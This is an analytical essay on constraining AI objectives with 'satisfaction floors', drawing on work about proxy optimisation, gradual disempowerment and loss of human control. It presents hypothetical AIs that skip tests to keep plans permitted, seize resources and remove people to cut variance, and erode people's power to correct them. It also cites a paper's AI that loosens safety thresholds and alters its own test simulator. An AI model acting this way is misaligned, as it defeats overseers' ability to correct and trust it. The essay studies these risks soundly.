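No experiment can detect some of an action's effects. MacAskill and Mogensen describe someone who drives to buy milk and slightly delays the traffic. Even a tiny delay can change who is born, so the trip may lead to the birth of a different child, who grows up, drives and affects further births. Over time, the trip causes some fatal accidents and prevents others, and nobody can tell in advance which.

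Many moral theories hold that reasons against harming people are stronger than reasons to benefit them. If so, the accidents that a drive to the supermarket prevents don't make up for those it causes. MacAskill and Mogensen compare the driver to someone who can win a dollar by shaking a box of magic dice that saves a life on a low roll and kills somebody on a high one. Most people who believe in a strong duty not to harm would refuse to shake the box. By the same reasoning, they should refuse to make the drive, and should do as little as possible with their lives. MacAskill and Mogensen consider this conclusion absurd and a reason to doubt such theories.

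*deontology the paralysis argument and altruistic longtermism*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that a duty not to harm can give way when the benefit is large enough compared with the harm, so that killing one person to save billions is permissible. A satisfaction floor is stricter, because no benefit justifies breaching it. If an AI's work changes who is born, someone the floor protects will probably die in an accident that would not otherwise have happened. The AI would therefore have to do nothing if the floor applies to actual outcomes and the baseline is the world without the AI.

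One objection, based on the non-identity problem, is that an action does not make its victims worse off if they would never have existed without it. MacAskill and Mogensen answer that the victims need not owe their existence to the action, even if the drivers who hit them do. This answer is even stronger for a fixed list of people, because everyone on the list is already alive.

The philosopher James Lenman holds that effects nobody could foresee are usually morally irrelevant. MacAskill and Mogensen find this rule implausible if "foreseeable" means more likely than some fixed threshold. Suppose that pressing a button has a chance of killing one person that falls just below the threshold. Someone who then learns that the button would kill a million people with the same probability should reconsider pressing it. An AI that ignored every risk below a fixed probability could therefore take a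 small chance of catastrophe.

MacAskill and Mogensen's solution is to devote one's life to improving the very long-term future, because the expected benefits could be large enough to outweigh the unforeseeable harms. This doesn't work for a floor, since gains to some people never make up for another person's loss.

A floor on expected satisfaction avoids paralysis. The trip to the supermarket is as likely to save any given person as to kill them, so it leaves everyone's expected satisfaction about the same. MacAskill and Mogensen reject this reply because it would also permit the ambulance. But an AI's designer can treat the two cases differently by applying the expected floor at every decision. The AI then has to brake once it sees the pedestrian, but it may drive to the supermarket because it never learns whom the trip will harm.

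This solution gives the AI a reason to avoid finding out who will be harmed. Suppose a medicine helps almost everyone but kills one person in a million, and nobody knows whom. Giving it to everyone passes an expected floor. If a cheap test could identify the people at risk, the AI could run it and leave them out. But if the AI plans to add the medicine to a city's water supply, it can't leave them out, and the test results would make a permitted plan forbidden. An AI trying to carry out the plan would do better not to run the test. A designer would have to require the AI to look for likely victims before acting, and would have to decide how thorough that search must be.

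## What the floor leaves unprotected

The criterion places no limits on an AI's actions beyond meeting everyone's floor. The AI can therefore change anything that satisfaction doesn't measure, and V may not measure those things either.

### Variables nobody mentioned

The computer scientist Stuart Russell described this problem in a short comment, *Of myths and moonshine* (2014). If a system's objective depends on only some of the variables it can affect, it will often push the others to extreme values, which is very bad if people care about one of them. Russell compares this to King Midas, who got the golden touch he wished for and could no longer eat. An AI could build over parks simply because it has a use for the land, and a satisfaction floor protects them only as far as losing them would push someone below their present level.

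*AGI is likely to be cautious*, a reply to Russell, objects that extreme values are likely only if the AI knows its environment perfectly. An AI that can't tell what a drastic change will do has some reason to avoid it.

But uncertainty can also make an AI seek more control, as it does when the AI maximises the probability that everyone meets their floor. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* imagines an AI that has to keep the production of widgets at 15 and loses the square of any miss. Its expected loss is

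variance + (average − 15)².

Ordinary work gets the average right, but to reduce the variance, the AI might build spare capacity, take over its suppliers and remove people who get in the way.

The AI can make people fall below the floor less often by making their satisfaction steadier. Suppose Ana's satisfaction follows a bell curve with an average of 8.5 and a standard deviation of 1. She is then below her floor of 8 about 31% of the time. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.25 lowers that to about 2%, although she is no more satisfied on average. The AI could achieve this by choosing her work, her company and her news for her.

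### When a proxy omits something

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) formalizes this concern as a theorem. It describes the world as a list of attributes that people care about, each with a lowest possible value. People are better off when any attribute rises, but resources are limited, so raising one eventually means lowering another. The designer gives the AI a proxy objective that covers only some of the attributes, and the AI raises it as far as it can.

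If the world settles into a final state, every attribute omitted from the proxy ends up at its lowest value. If one were any higher, the AI could lower it and use the freed resources to improve the proxy.

This isn't always a disaster, since the lowest value may be tolerable or the gains elsewhere may outweigh the loss. A second theorem gives conditions under which any incomplete proxy does serious harm. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough. Optimising the proxy then eventually reduces people's utility to any given level, however low, no matter how good the starting point.

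In their example, a recommender system affects advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. An even split gives 5 each, for a total of 20. If the proxy covers only revenue and engagement, and no attribute can fall below zero, the AI ends up with about 7.1 for each of those and nothing for the others, a total of 14.1. In the researchers' own run, utility rose at first and fell only later, so the early results would have encouraged a designer.

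*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that an AI optimising a proxy doesn't always cause harm, because the result depends on the measure, the available choices and the environment. For a satisfaction floor, much depends on whether what it omits competes for resources with the AI's goals.

### How control can run down

A floor may omit people's power to change course. This power includes having engineers who can run the electricity grid without the AI, officials who understand what the AI is doing, and elections that make a difference. Suppose V is economic output, and that output, people's satisfaction and their power to change course share 12 units of resources. Each unit raises one of the three by a point.

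| | Output | Satisfaction | Power to change course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| No floor | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Satisfaction floor, after 10 years | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Satisfaction floor, after 20 years | 7 | 5 | 0 |

The floor prevents the ruin in the second row, but it means the AI can get resources for more output only by reducing people's power to change course. Satisfaction stays at 5 throughout, so an annual survey would never show a problem.

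Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. One is to hold every omitted attribute at its present value. In the example, the AI could then raise output only by finding new resources. If it increased the total from 12 to 20, output could reach 11 without any loss of control. This is difficult because the AI has to leave alone a long list of things that nobody has written down.

The other remedy is to let people revise the objective at regular intervals, each time to cover the attributes that currently do people the most good per unit of resources. The researchers prove that every step can then be an improvement, provided the AI wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with how often people intervene. If the AI may waste resources, the only choice that is safe in the worst case is to switch it off immediately. Under further assumptions, combining the two remedies leads to the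 best achievable state.

Revising the objective regularly works only while people can still change it. Someone who misses the parks can ask the AI to restore them, but in the table, nobody can make it do so after 20 years. Losing control of the AI therefore does more damage than losing most other goods, because people also lose the means of getting those goods back.

Adding control to V may not protect control. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies proxies that include everything people care about but trade things off at the wrong rates. Such a proxy can lead to a bad outcome whenever there is a bad state in which no attribute can rise without another falling. The paper's example is a restaurant AI that values the number of meals and customer satisfaction but sacrifices satisfaction completely to serve more meals. Likewise, if V counted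 a point of control as half a point of output, the AI in the table would still reduce control to zero.

Cross and colleagues prove that such proxies exist, but not that training is likely to produce one. A separate floor for each attribute would block these proxies, because an outcome can't be worse than today overall if no attribute falls below today's level. But the designer would have to list every attribute, and the AI could not let any of them fall below today's level, even for a large gain in another.

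### Satisfied people without influence

The table assumes a trade-off between output and people's power to change course. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives reasons to expect one. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work. Once AI can do the work, companies that keep people in charge lose business to companies that don't. A state that taxes AI profits instead of wages has less reason to listen to its citizens. People could lose their influence this way without any AI trying to seize power.

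In the extreme version, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and many people can't afford necessities, which would breach a fixed-date floor. In the milder version, people stay rich through investments or government payments, but AI systems make more and more of the decisions. Kulveit and colleagues say that humanity would then lose the ability to direct resources towards its own ends, but that quality of life need not fall below current levels, so a satisfaction floor allows this outcome.

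Even the extreme version could pass a test against a no-AI baseline if the designer compares each company's AI with a world in which its rivals still replace their staff. Davidad's baseline avoids this problem because no powerful AI acts in it.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A long pause would give people more time to notice what was happening and respond.

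Another reply is that people's preferences already cover control. Kulveit and colleagues themselves define alignment as the degree to which a system satisfies what humans want. If Ana wants a say in how her country is run, losing it lowers her preference fulfilment, so a floor on preference fulfilment takes the loss into account. If she doesn't want a say, it is less clear that she has lost anything.

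This is a good reason to prefer preference fulfilment to felt satisfaction, but it doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose living in a democracy is worth 1 point to each of 100 million voters. An AI offers each of them a convenience worth 0.02 points in return for letting it vote on their behalf. Each acceptance costs everyone a hundred-millionth of a point, which is too small to measure. Once they have all accepted, everyone is 0.98 points worse off. An AI would detect this breach if it assessed the whole outcome in advance, but not if it checked each agreement separately, because each one would appear to be a gain.

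People also value control as a form of insurance. Losing the power to correct an AI may make no difference until the AI does something people dislike, just as cancelling a fire policy makes no difference to a household until there is a fire. How much this insurance is worth depends on how likely the AI is to fail. If the AI makes that estimate itself and is overconfident, it will conclude that people lose almost nothing by giving up control over it. It could also change people's preference for control, as it could any other preference, by persuading them that governing is a chore.

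### What a minimum is worth

People could also keep control and still end up with much less than they might have had. Kosoy's lower bound, in which an AI builds a private utopia for each person, is far more generous than a satisfaction floor. Each utopia would be as isolated from the others as its owner wanted, and groups could share one. Wei Dai, who writes about AI and philosophy, worried that a utilitarian would find even this outcome hardly better than ruin.

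Dai guessed that private utopias lie about midway between ruin and the best possible global utopia on a logarithmic scale, where each equal step multiplies the value by the same factor. If ruin is worth 1 and the best future is worth 10²⁰, the midpoint is 10¹⁰. That is ten billion times as good as ruin but only one ten-billionth as good as the best future, so on a linear scale it is almost indistinguishable from ruin.

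Dai isn't a utilitarian, but thinks it quite possible that something close to utilitarianism is right, and wants a future that won't be a huge disappointment whatever people conclude after long reflection. Kosoy answered that if most people turned out to be utilitarians, a bargain among them would produce a universe that utilitarians liked. Dai then asked what would happen if people would have become utilitarians without AI but not with it.

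Another participant thought that people with a trustworthy AI adviser might gradually improve on their first utopias. Dai worried that some would ask the AI to make them more moral when they really wanted fewer doubts about their existing beliefs. The value of a lower bound therefore depends partly on whether people can still change their minds once they have it. Kosoy's own, more practical standard is that a settlement should be much better than ruin, and good enough that nobody would start a war or an AI race to get something better.

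*Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025), a series of essays partly written with Fin Moorhouse, argues that many moral views besides utilitarianism imply a similar loss. The essays describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people at any time, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. War has ended, nature has recovered and animals hardly suffer. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that even this world could miss most of the value humanity could achieve. It might be far too small, since about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. Its people might also treat digital minds badly or misunderstand what makes a life go well.

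One such mistake could eliminate most of the future's value if that value is a product of several factors instead of a sum. With five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average factor is 0.5 but the average product is only about 0.03. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that future people could engineer themselves and their children to be highly satisfied with mediocre circumstances, so high satisfaction would be poor evidence that they had avoided such a mistake.

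MacAskill gives an example in which humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century and the future, if humanity survives, is 10% as good as it could be. Making survival certain would add 20% × 10% = 2% of the best future's value. Making the future as good as possible, with survival still at 80%, would add 80% × 90% = 72%.

These numbers depend on how good an ordinary happy future is. Suppose a satisfaction floor raised the chance of survival from 80% to 90%. With MacAskill's figures, that would add one percentage point of the best future's value. If a common-sense utopia is instead 90% as good as the best future, it would add nine percentage points.

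That more contented view is easiest to defend if value is bounded, meaning there is a limit to how good a future can be. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that most bounded views don't help. If the limit applies to the whole universe, humanity's contribution is probably such a small part of the total that doubling the contribution still roughly doubles its value. If the limit applies only to the difference humanity makes, the result depends on how good and bad things combine. When they count separately, using as little as one part in 10²² of humanity's resources for bad ends could keep the future from being mostly great. When bad things are subtracted from good ones before the limit applies, a great future is easier to reach, but a tiny change in the balance can turn a future no better than extinction into a nearly ideal one.

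MacAskill and Moorhouse's way of measuring value also has implausible results. If a pleasant future is worth less than half as much as the best one, a coin toss between the best future and extinction is better than a guarantee of the pleasant one. They acknowledge that this isn't intuitively obvious, and that calling the gamble better doesn't mean anyone should take it. People deciding what to allow a powerful AI to do have good reason to refuse such gambles, especially on behalf of others. MacAskill is also unsure how much anyone can do to improve the distant future, so he ranks that work as roughly as important as work on survival, rather than more important.

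Designers who adopt a floor can still use V to aim for the best future that the floor allows. But if they treat meeting the floor as success and neglect V, they may lose much more than they give up by adopting the floor.

### Other limits on what an AI may do

Other proposed limits protect different things and leave different gaps.

| Limit | What it protects | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
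| Satisfaction floor | Each person's present level | Contented people who can't change course |
| No catastrophe | Humanity as a whole | Ruin for Ana or Chi alone |
| Open options | The ability to choose differently later | Misery in the meantime |
| Rules of conduct | People's rights, such as consent | Harm that breaks no rule |
| Limited optimisation | Against extreme, unforeseen outcomes | Moderate harm and smaller benefits |

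In *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them*, Davidad plans to specify the absence of a catastrophe. The AI's score depends on the whole course of events, so a good ending can't excuse terrible means. The AI also runs on a shutdown timer, which regularly gives people a chance to change direction. In the example with output and control, a timer could stop the decline before people lost all control, as long as they could still manage without the AI when it stopped.

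A commenter objected that it may be impossible to specify one possible catastrophe, in which AI propaganda drives everyone effectively insane, without first specifying human values. Davidad answered that the AI would have to prove that its plans met a specification people had already written, so it would not need to make moral arguments. He also expected the proposal's safeguards against interference to steer the AI away from propaganda, but he conceded that someone could misuse the system by removing them. The problem is worse for a satisfaction floor, because people may be satisfied with what the propaganda has made them believe.

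MacAskill favours keeping options open. He hopes for what he calls "viatopia", a state in which the risk of catastrophe is very low, many moral views can flourish and society can still guide itself towards the best outcomes, whatever they turn out to be. Viatopia directly protects the power to change course, but it guarantees nothing to Chi, who could remain at 2 while others deliberate.

*Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) suggests treating privacy, consent, honesty and the protection of third parties as firm constraints where they matter, and goals such as helpfulness and style as preferences. A floor on felt satisfaction allows an AI to replace someone's friends with convincing imitations, but a rule against deception would prevent this.

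A designer can also limit how hard the AI optimises. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that a sufficiently capable AI with a fixed objective about outcomes tends to cause a catastrophe, because making the objective safe would take an impractical amount of information. The designer would have to identify safe outcomes and enough alternatives in case the first ones prove unattainable. In the paper's example, an AI tasked with reducing power outages loosens the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then alters the simulator that tests its code.

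They also prove that, under certain conditions, an AI with suitably limited capabilities can leave people better off than they were before any AI was deployed. The main theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of others, although they argue that a limited ability to generalise would not remove the problem. Limiting optimisation helps protect goods that nobody thought to list, which a satisfaction floor can't do, but it also reduces what the AI can achieve.

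A designer could combine several of these limits, for instance by adding a floor on control to the floor on satisfaction. But power is even more unequal than satisfaction, so a floor that protected each person's present power would let a dictator veto an election. It would be better to protect what people can do together, such as switching off the AI or voting to change its objective. Chi could still be outvoted, and then only the floor on satisfaction would protect her, which guarantees her a 2.
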